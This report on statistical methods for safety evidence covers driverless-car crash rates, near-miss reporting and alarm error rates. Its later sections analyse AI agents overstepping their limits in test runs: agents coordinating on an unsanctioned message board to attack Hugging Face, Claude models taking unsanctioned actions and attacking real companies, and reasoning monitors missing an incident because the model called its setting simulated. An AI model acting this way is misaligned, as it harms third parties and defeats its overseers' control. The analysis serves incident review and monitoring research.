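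Early comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers reached different conclusions about which crashed more often. One found that Google's cars in Mountain View, California, had 2.19 police-reportable crashes per million miles between 2009 and 2015, compared with 6.06 for human drivers. Another found a higher crash rate for driverless cars, even though they drove in easier conditions. The cars had driven too few miles to settle the question.

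In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 crashes of driverless cars in California to five crashes of human-driven cars. Each human-driven crash happened within five miles of the driverless one, on the same type of road, and at a similar time of the day and week.

Abdel-Aty and Ding compared the circumstances of crashes of driverless cars with those of crashes of human-driven cars. The design resembles a case-control study, but an ordinary one would compare crashes with uneventful driving and look at who was at the wheel. They found that crashes of driverless cars were more likely than crashes of human-driven cars to happen at dawn or dusk (odds ratio 5.25) or while turning (1.99), and less likely to happen in rain (0.34) or while going straight (0.30).

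These figures can't show which kind of car is more likely to crash. If driverless cars crashed ten times as often as human-driven cars in every situation, but drove in the same conditions, every odds ratio would be 1. The researchers acknowledge in their methods section that they aren't comparing crashes with non-crashes, because driverless and human-driven cars differ too much in number and amount of driving. But in the abstract they write that driverless cars' accidents "generally have a lower chance of occurring", which their design can't establish.

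Later figures from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, illustrate the problem. Through June 2026, its cars were in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers over the same distance. One car ran into the back of another in 88 of Waymo's crashes and 169 of the expected human ones, so Waymo had 48% fewer of these crashes per mile. They still made up nearly half of Waymo's crashes, compared with a sixth of the human ones, because Waymo avoided an even larger share of other types, including 96% of crashes at intersections. A study of crashes alone would therefore give an odds ratio of about 4.7 for this type, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are especially prone to it.

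Another weakness of the dawn and dusk result is that it reverses in the full data, where only 3.5% of automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The result for rain also reverses, with 11% of automated vehicles' crashes happening in rain and 5% of human drivers'. Part of the reason may be that the full data cover the whole country and include cars with driver assistance, which a person still has to supervise. But matching on time of day also leaves few sets in which one crash happened at dawn or dusk and another didn't, so the 5.25 figure may be based on few crashes.

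Reporting rules also affect the results. Companies must report even light contact between a driverless car and another object, while human drivers often don't call the police after a minor bump. Abdel-Aty and Ding found that fatal injuries were much rarer in driverless cars' crashes than in human drivers' crashes, with an odds ratio of 0.10. Some of that difference must come from the many minor crashes that only the companies reported.

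### Driverless cars: crashes per mile

Researchers need to know how many miles were driven to compare the risk of crashing. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates they had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

| | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
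| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar in all five places, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the benchmark.

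#### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then make three important choices.

The researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had one crash in 100. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody has the same crash rate as each of them. An analyst who used one crash per 200 miles as the human rate would wrongly conclude that the driverless car was twice as dangerous. The average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles, so this error would nearly halve the human benchmark.

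Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for injury crashes that police never hear about, which the US road safety regulator estimates are 32% of the total. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction is based on national data, and underreporting may be higher or lower in these cities.

Crashes in which an airbag inflates are a useful check because Waymo applies no correction to them. It still finds a reduction of 82%. Human drivers probably fail to report some of these crashes too, which would make the true reduction slightly larger.

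Finally, they weight the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drive. Crash rates are generally higher in the dense parts of a city, so if Waymo does half of its driving downtown, downtown crash rates make up half of the benchmark. The matching is much less close than Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, made it sound when it described the comparison as one with people driving identical routes over the same period. The official mileage figures are annual averages, so the researchers can't match on time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night.

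#### Disputes about the comparison

The first objection, which Quartz attributes to analysts, is that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark partly addresses this because it also comes from surface streets in the same areas. But we can't infer from the results how the cars would perform on freeways, in snow or in a town Waymo has never mapped.

People also disagree about which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as people in old cars with fewer safety features. It can show whether replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody has the mileage data to build a local benchmark of sober drivers or of human taxi drivers.

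The evidence about the age of the cars is better. In a study of 25 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those driving recent models, so having newer vehicles explains little of the difference.

Reporting thresholds would be a serious problem if Waymo compared all collisions. In 41% of the collisions it reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour, and police data contain few human crashes that mild. Comparing only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment avoids most of this problem. For injuries, the remaining difference probably makes Waymo look worse, because Waymo counts any alleged injury.

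The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it rests on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and it leaves the case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. If two more crashes turned out to have caused serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%, which is still very large.

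Deaths are too rare to compare. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a rate of one death per 108 million miles in California. At that rate, we would expect two or three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, but a car no safer than a human driver would have roughly an 8% chance of covering that distance without any. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

Waymo also has an interest in the result. Its staff developed the benchmark and supply the mileage, and Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. But the company has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, which can investigate if reports seem to be missing. Waymo published the method in peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the crash list, the mileage and the benchmark data, so an outside researcher could redo the calculations with different assumptions.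 The choices described above affect the size of the reduction, but no reasonable set of them seems likely to eliminate it.

### Whole systems and particular practices

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is much stronger than the evidence about updating a website or validating a medical device, but it applies to the system as a whole. Waymo's cars have different sensors from a person, can't be impaired by alcohol, stay within speed limits, and can get help from remote staff in situations the software can't handle. Another company can't learn from the comparison which of these features to copy. The comparison also combines many versions of the software, so it doesn't show whether a particular update made the cars safer.

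Waymo could study a single practice by comparing miles driven with and without it, but this would take far more data than comparing Waymo with human drivers. Suppose a safeguard cuts injury crashes by a fifth, from 0.84 to 0.67 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual level of significance, Waymo would have to drive about 420 million miles with the safeguard and another 420 million without it. Four million miles would have been enough to detect the difference between Waymo and human drivers, because it is so much larger.

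The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Developers might learn fairly quickly that one agent causes far fewer incidents than another, but they could need years to learn from incidents alone whether an approval step contributed to the difference. In the meantime, they would need to rely on more frequent events, such as blocked actions, or on tests that change one thing at a time.

The website and device researchers did study particular practices, but neither group got a clear answer. Vasek and Moore could see which sites had current software but not how often hackers attacked them. Lee and colleagues identified devices that lacked validation, but they didn't know how many people used them. Both studies are still useful because they rule out some simple claims. The website data are not evidence that sites with current software suffer fewer break-ins, and the unadjusted recall rates are a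 poor guide to how many recalls a clinical study would prevent.

Researchers can sometimes avoid these problems by assigning a practice at random. Moore describes an experiment in which he and Vasek tested whether warnings help to clean up websites that spread malicious software. For every such address submitted to StopBadware, an anti-malware organisation, over two months, they randomly chose whether to send those responsible for the site no report, a brief one or a detailed one. After 16 days, 45% of the sites with no report were clean, compared with 49% with a brief report and 62% with a detailed one. Because they chose at random, the researchers didn't have to worry that the detailed reports had gone to more careful owners.

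## Near-misses and false alarms as evidence

Near-misses and alarms are far more common than serious AI incidents. But they are good evidence about harm only if near-misses have much the same causes as harms and someone also checks cases where no alarm went off.

### The common-cause hypothesis

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. He argued that all three kinds have the same main causes. Safety researchers now call this the *common-cause hypothesis*. If it is true, a factory can prevent the disabling accident by studying the 300 harmless ones.

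Heinrich had little evidence that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. According to Wright (2002), *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, he analysed 50,000 accidents, apparently assigned the causes himself, and allowed only one cause for each. The 1980 edition of his book, co-authored with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, rejects the idea. In its figures, handling materials accounts for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounts for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any temporary disabilities. A company that studied only its minor injuries would teach safe lifting and might overlook electrical hazards.

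The safety researcher Andrew Hale made a similar point about a Dutch chemical plant. Almost all the injuries that kept people off work there happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs, so they revealed little about the risk of an explosion. Hale thinks accidents mainly share causes with the near-misses that could have turned into them. This view seems the most sensible one for AI agents too. A blocked command to delete a database is much better evidence about how an agent might delete one than a thousand badly formatted reports are.

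Wright objects that many critics confuse how often accidents cause severe injuries with why accidents happen. Poor training, for example, could cause both a strained back and an electrocution. To test the hypothesis properly, she collected 240 events from one British rail company: 17 that injured or killed someone, 25 that damaged property and 198 near-misses. She coded their causes using 21 factors, such as inattention, and compared each factor's share of the causes across levels of severity.

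Only three factors differed significantly. Training, procedures and knowledge-based errors (mistakes from not knowing enough about the situation) each made up a larger share of the causes of injuries than of near-misses. Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf published the test in a journal article in 2004.

Wright calls this "qualified support" for the hypothesis. The evidence is limited because the 17 injury events supplied only 78 of the 750 causes, so a factor that made up 5% of the causes of near-misses would have had to be more than twice as common among the causes of injuries to count as different. Technical faults made up about 14% of the causes of near-misses and 5% of the causes of injuries, but even that gap was not significant under the strict threshold Wright used to allow for several comparisons.

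The injuries had also been investigated more thoroughly. The most serious events led to formal inquiries, while many of the near-misses came from confidential staff reports, which investigators could not follow up by interviewing witnesses. The injuries averaged 4.6 causes each and the near-misses 2.9. Wright therefore compared shares instead of counts, but shares can also mislead. Drivers know when they lost concentration but may not know what their training left out, so part of the difference in training and procedures could come from differences in the investigations.

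Other tests of whether accidents and near-misses share causes give mixed results. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near-misses when Dutch trains passed red signals. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) analysed 16 French aviation reports and found some support for shared causes, but suggested that factors might interact differently in accidents, near-misses and normal work. Salminen and colleagues found in 1992 that fatal and non-fatal industrial accidents had significantly different causes.

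Evidence that near-miss programmes prevent harm is also thin. Woodier's *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (2023) reviewed 233 articles on health care and other safety-critical industries. It found no evidence that learning from near-misses had made patients safer, and only limited evidence of benefits in the other industries. People often assumed there was a benefit because they accepted the common-cause hypothesis.

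Even if near-misses and harms had identical causes, a reviewer would still need uneventful cases. Inattentive drivers also complete many journeys without incident, and Wright's data don't include those. The reviewer also can't use near-misses as the comparison group for harms, because a practice that reduces both equally will seem to do nothing, as in the earlier example. This problem grows as the causes of near-misses and harms become more alike, even though near-misses then become more useful as extra failures to study.

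### What pilots' reports can establish

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident but had no way of telling pilots at other airlines.

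The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report voluntarily and in confidence. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA won't fine people or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they report it within ten days and meet certain other conditions. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and can alert whoever is able to fix the problem. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026.

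One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for it. Correcting the chart did not require knowing how many pilots had flown the pattern safely.

The FAA warns that people generally should not use the reports to determine distributions or trends. Nobody investigates the reports, apart from the alerts. Some people don't report an event because they have never heard of the system or don't think the event is serious enough, while others report mainly to protect themselves from a penalty.

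The number of reports can change for reasons other than safety. NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the early days of its reporting program and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft. An analyst who saw only the reports might have credited the drop to a new safety rule.

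NASA tried to measure incident rates directly. Between 2001 and 2004 it surveyed more than 29,000 pilots, asking how many hours they had flown and how many safety incidents they had seen. The hours flown would have supplied the missing denominator. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported that the National Research Council found several faults in the survey's design and advised against using the data for rates or trends.

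Counts are more useful when a reporting system captures nearly every event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, partly because several groups of people report them. Perfect reporting would raise that count by only about a tenth. AI companies could perhaps reach similar coverage for events that their software logs automatically, such as a blocked command, but probably not for events that an employee has to notice and choose to report.

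### How people judge a near-miss

Collecting near-misses is of little use if people read them as reassurance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, including skipping a review under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded. In another a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because of a lucky alignment with the sun. In the third the spacecraft was lost.

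Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both well above the manager who lost the spacecraft. In further experiments, people who were told about earlier near-misses chose a riskier option than people who were not, because the near-misses made the danger feel smaller.

A near-miss shows that a hazard can arise, but also that it doesn't always do harm, so some reassurance can be reasonable if we had expected harm. But someone who already knows the odds of a gamble learns nothing about them from winning once. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating their beliefs sensibly, and concluded that the drop in perceived risk did not necessarily match any drop in the real risk.

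Wording can reverse the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. A report on an AI agent might encourage the first view with "command failed, no data lost", and the second with "the agent tried to delete the customer records and failed only because the connection dropped."

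These were hypothetical choices, but data from real airlines show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It used a regression for counts of rare events that compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines can't explain the result. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses without a clear sign of danger.

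Chance could account for some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents, because an unusually bad year tends to precede a more normal one, but it is a less likely explanation for learning from other airlines. The researchers also couldn't assign near-misses at random, and airlines may vary over time in how fully they report the less obvious ones. Still, the experiments suggest that staff may have treated the less obvious near-misses as flights that went well, which could explain the gap.

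### Recording what prevented the harm

To avoid this mistake, reviewers should record what stopped each near-miss from becoming an incident.

| What prevented the harm | Example | What a reviewer should ask next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard | The permission system refused an agent's command to delete a database | How often does the same safeguard fail? |
| Recovery | An engineer noticed the deletion and restored the data before anyone needed it | Would anyone have noticed at night or during a busy week? |
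| Chance | The agent mistyped the database's name and deleted an empty one | What would have stopped it if it had typed the name correctly? |

A model that abandons its own attack, as one of Anthropic's Claude models did, belongs under recovery, although no outside safeguard stopped it.

Whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm in a near-miss can change how effective the safeguard looks. Suppose a company's log contains 20 near-misses and two harms, all involving actions that a person was supposed to approve. If the approver stopped all 20 near-misses, approval worked in 20 of 22 cases (91%), but if the approver stopped five and luck prevented the other 15, it worked in only five of 22 (23%). A log that records only the number of near-misses and harms would be the same in both cases.

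It is harder to record how bad the outcome could have been. In the confidential rail reporting system that Wright used, staff rated a third of the reported events as potentially fatal. She suspected that some exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, while others imagined everything going wrong at once. A separate scale for the system's administrators also proved unreliable. The danger of passing a red signal depends largely on where it happens, because it is harmless where no other train can cross the track. For an AI agent, the equivalent facts are which systems it could reach, whether anyone could undo its action, and whether a backup existed. Reviewers can usually establish these facts more reliably than guess the worst case.

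### Why missed harms make alarms look too quiet

An alarm can miss a hazard or sound when there is none, but incident reviewers see only the misses.

The sepsis model made by Epic, an electronic health records company, is an old but unusually clear example. It was supposed to warn doctors about patients who were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

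| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet would have raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts concerned patients with sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one. Many of the correct alerts added little because doctors had already started treatment in time. Only 183 of these concerned patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and has since revised the model.

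A reviewer who investigated only patients harmed by untreated sepsis would find all of them among the 1,709 missed cases or the alerts that doctors ignored. Almost any change that produces more alerts will reduce misses, even if the extra alerts are no better than random, so lowering the threshold would seem to this reviewer like the obvious recommendation. If the hospital had added alerts for a random half of the patients without one, it would have caught about 850 more cases of sepsis, halving the misses. It would also have added almost 14,900 false alarms, which the reviewer would never have seen.

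False alarms can cause misses. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts from AI monitors heavily burden the people who must check them. If a monitor flags 80% of an agent's dangerous actions and staff read 90% of the alerts carefully, they will catch 72% of the dangerous actions. A more sensitive setting might flag 95% but produce so many alerts that staff read only 60% carefully, in which case they would catch 57%. A reviewer who looked only at the missed actions might then ask for an even more sensitive monitor.

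Designers of AI safeguards have started to report both kinds of error. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic built to stop people from tricking its Claude models into helping with weapons such as biological ones. Of 10,000 artificial attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the filters raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

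Even at a rate that low, most alarms can be false. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. In a million conversations, the filters would stop about 82 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and cause about 3,800 needless refusals, or 46 for every attack stopped. That may well be worthwhile to prevent help with a biological weapon, but it wouldn't be to prevent rude jokes. To judge whether a filter is worthwhile, a reviewer needs to know both error rates, how often attacks occur, and how much harm each kind of error does.

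An alert followed by no harm isn't necessarily a false alarm. If a monitor warns that an agent is about to delete live data and someone stops it in time, the hazard was real. An analyst who counts every alert without harm as false will make the monitor look worse the more often people act on its warnings.

### Verification bias

Wong and colleagues could fill in the second row of the table because they used medical records to determine which patients had sepsis, whether or not the model had flagged them. Companies often check only the cases that their alarm flags, which leads to what epidemiologists call *verification bias*. If the hospital had done that, it would have found 843 cases of sepsis, all with alerts, and might have concluded that the model missed nobody.

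Checking a few of the other cases doesn't remove the bias unless the analyst adjusts for how few were checked. Suppose the hospital had also examined a random one in 20 of the patients without an alert. It would have found about 85 of the 1,709 missed cases. Adding only these to the 843 would suggest that the model caught 91% of sepsis cases. But each of the 85 represents 20 patients, so the hospital should estimate about 1,700 missed cases, which gives the correct figure of 33%. This adjustment works only if the hospital picks patients at random. If doctors examined the patients who looked most ill, multiplying by 20 would exaggerate the number of misses.

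Random checks work less well for rare hazards. If a company reads 1,500 of its 30,000 unflagged agent runs and finds nothing wrong, up to about 60 of the 30,000 could still be hazardous, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests found trouble in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of one run in 20 would have missed all six about three times out of four.

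A company can improve its chances by reading a larger share of the most suspicious runs, such as those with unexpected network traffic, and a smaller share of the rest. If it chooses at random within each group and records the shares, it can weight the results as the hospital did. It can also plant known hazards and count how many the alarm catches, as Sharma and colleagues did with artificial attacks, though real attackers may try things the testers didn't think of.

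Reports from people offer another check on an automated monitor. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes incidents that neither noticed, but the overlap between two sources can give a rough estimate of their number. Suppose a monitor detects 60 incidents and users report 50, with 30 incidents appearing in both sets. The monitor caught 30 of the users' 50, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all incidents, there were 100 in total, and neither the monitor nor the users noticed 20 of them.

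The calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to detect incidents that users notice than incidents they miss. That is doubtful for AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many serious failures look plausible enough to pass for ordinary work. Users and monitors would both tend to overlook these failures, so the true number of unnoticed incidents would probably be higher than 20.

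## Comparing runs within an incident, and replaying it

Developers and evaluators usually give an AI agent the same task many times and log every step, so after an incident, reviewers can compare the runs that went wrong with other runs of the same task. Investigators of a train crash can rarely do this. If the developer still has the model, reviewers can also return to a point in the log, change one detail and see what the model does next. Investigators of the 2026 OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic incidents had such records but didn't always look at the uneventful runs.

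### Agents on an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages. According to Greenblatt, who carried out the METR and Redwood investigation with two METR staff members, about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

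By those totals, 58% of the agents on the board joined, but some of the 1,200 had probably stopped running before the attack began. The investigators also counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and more than 90% of them joined. This second figure is a better guide to how an agent on the board would react, because it covers only agents that had the chance to take part.

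The 50 or so agents that stayed out would make a useful comparison group. The investigators used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it labeled 97 as seeking information about how the benchmark would score them. That may be why they joined, but an analyst would first need to know how many of the agents that stayed out were seeking the same information.

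The same applies to ethical doubts. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed away. Doubts therefore don't reliably stop an agent, but to find out whether they help at all, an analyst would have to compare how often joiners and non-joiners expressed them.

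The investigators' figures allow a rough comparison between models. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set, 1,074 came from an internal OpenAI research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The investigators estimate that about 95% of the attackers were the research model and 5% were Sol. If so, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of Sol's. But the two models may have been running at different times. An analyst would also need to know how many agents OpenAI launched with each model to tell which model was more likely to find the board.

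### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps." Nearly every agent in a set selected this way will have had something to do with an intrusion, so an estimate from it of how often agents joined the attack would be close to 100%, whatever the true rate.

The investigators asked for a broader set and received the 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for the board's location. To test how complete this set was, they drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI model search the transcripts for the author of each one. The model traced 93 messages to a particular action and probably found the agent behind another six. With the earlier, smaller set, the investigators had identified who wrote only three of 15 messages about the attack, though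 OpenAI later found six.

This is a good check, and other reviewers could copy it. But it only shows that few agents *on the board* are missing. It doesn't cover the tens of thousands of agents that never posted there.

### Did impossible tasks drive agents to the board?

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the flaw the agent is supposed to use. According to Greenblatt, impossible tasks drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the board. The logs fit that account, since the agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible before it posted its first request for help.

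The obvious test is to compare how often agents on and off the board had impossible tasks. The investigators didn't make this comparison, because their analysis includes only agents that used the board at some point. The 30 to 40% figure for the whole benchmark is a rough substitute. They write that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat through shared software "usually" had impossible tasks. If that means more than half, the odds of having an impossible task were at least 1.5 times as high among these agents as across the benchmark. Impossible tasks were therefore probably more common among these agents, provided that OpenAI ran each task about equally often. Reviewers should also use the program itself to judge whether a task is impossible, since an agent that has failed for hours may call a hard task impossible.

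Even so, most agents with impossible tasks can't have used the board. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", and 30% of them, or 6,000, had impossible tasks. At most 1,200 agents were on the board, so at least 80% of the 6,000 never used it. Removing impossible tasks from the benchmark might help a great deal, but something else must have determined which agents found the board.

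To find out what led some agents to use the board, a reviewer could pair each of them with an agent that had the same task and model but never used it, and compare their budgets or tools. OpenAI's records should contain many such pairs because it gave the same task to several agents. A reviewer studying the effect of impossible tasks would have to match agents on model and budget but not on task. Matching on running time as well would hide part of the effect, because an impossible task keeps an agent running, which gives it more time to find the board.

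The analyst also can't treat the 700 attackers as 700 independent pieces of evidence. After one agent reported a way in that had worked, participation rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. Statistically, this is closer to one event with 700 participants, so a confidence interval that assumes 700 independent agents would be far too narrow.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's test is easier to analyse because it was smaller and AISI reviewed every run. AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. It reports how many runs used each of the two models that misbehaved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions involved Claude Mythos 5.

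| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but it also had more runs than any other model, and many of its actions came from one agent pursuing a single line of activity. The share of runs is therefore a fairer measure than the number of actions, and the difference is still large by that measure. If all seven models were equally likely to misbehave, the chance that at least nine of the ten runs would involve Mythos 5 would be about 1 in 3,000.

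That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Some of the later misbehaviour may therefore have spread from one run to another, which would make a cluster of nine less surprising.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%. They averaged only nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without incident about one time in eight. The data are good evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the others as a group, but they can't rule out a similar rate of misbehavior in any one of the five.

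#### Misconfigured prompts

In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it could complete the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but notes that some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. So a misconfigured prompt isn't necessary for this behaviour, though it could still make it much more likely.

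To measure that, a reviewer would also need to count misconfigured prompts in the uneventful runs. Suppose six of the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions had a misconfigured prompt. If six of the model's 34 uneventful runs also had one, the odds ratio would be about 9, and fixing the prompts would look like an important safeguard. If 23 of the 34 had one, the odds ratio would be about 1. AISI has the records for this calculation, although with only nine bad runs the result would be imprecise.

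#### Conditions that every run shared

Every run had open internet access and no purpose-built monitoring, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. We therefore can't learn how much each condition mattered by comparing the runs.

They were still important. Even without a comparison group, it's clear that an agent with no internet access couldn't have contacted a real software maintainer. The effect of live monitoring is harder to predict. To estimate it, AISI would have to compare these runs with similar monitored runs, or test the monitor on recorded transcripts.

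### Incidents hidden among uneventful runs

A comparison within an incident also assumes that reviewers have found all the runs that went wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's July search of about 141,000 runs missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed this in August while collecting material for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had unknowingly counted it among its uneventful runs for about seven months.

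Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but nothing else as serious. AISI has similarly searched about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

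A larger scan finds more incidents, but it doesn't necessarily give a better denominator for the rate of bad runs. Anthropic's July figures amounted to one bad run in about 23,500. With the fourth incident and the wider search, they come to seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The rate fell about 3,000-fold because most of the added runs had no realistic chance of ending in this kind of incident, not because the models became that much safer.

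All four incidents happened in tests by one outside partner and involved an internet connection left open by mistake. Estimating how dangerous that mistake is requires counting only the runs in which someone made it. If there were 7,000 such runs, one in 1,000 ended in an incident, but if there were 70, one in ten did.

#### When a hidden incident matters

A few hidden incidents hardly affect a large random sample of uneventful runs, but they matter more when harm is common. Suppose 40 of 100 runs without a safeguard cause harm, and 10 of 100 runs with it do. The odds ratio for lacking the safeguard is 6. If a scan misses half of the harmful runs in each group and the reviewer counts them as uneventful, the odds ratio falls to 4.75.

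Undetected incidents among the comparison runs matter most when the reviewer chooses runs that closely resemble the known incident. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs of the same test. If Anthropic had found only one of them, a careful reviewer looking for an uneventful run of the same model on the same test might have picked one of the other three by mistake. The two runs would have had nearly everything in common, including the attack, so comparing them would have taught the reviewer nothing about its cause. Reviewers should therefore read a comparison run as closely as the incident before using it.

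Automated searches can also miss more incidents from one model than from another. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors judged that nobody was at risk. If two models did harm equally often, the one better at explaining the harm away would appear safer.

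### How a replay works

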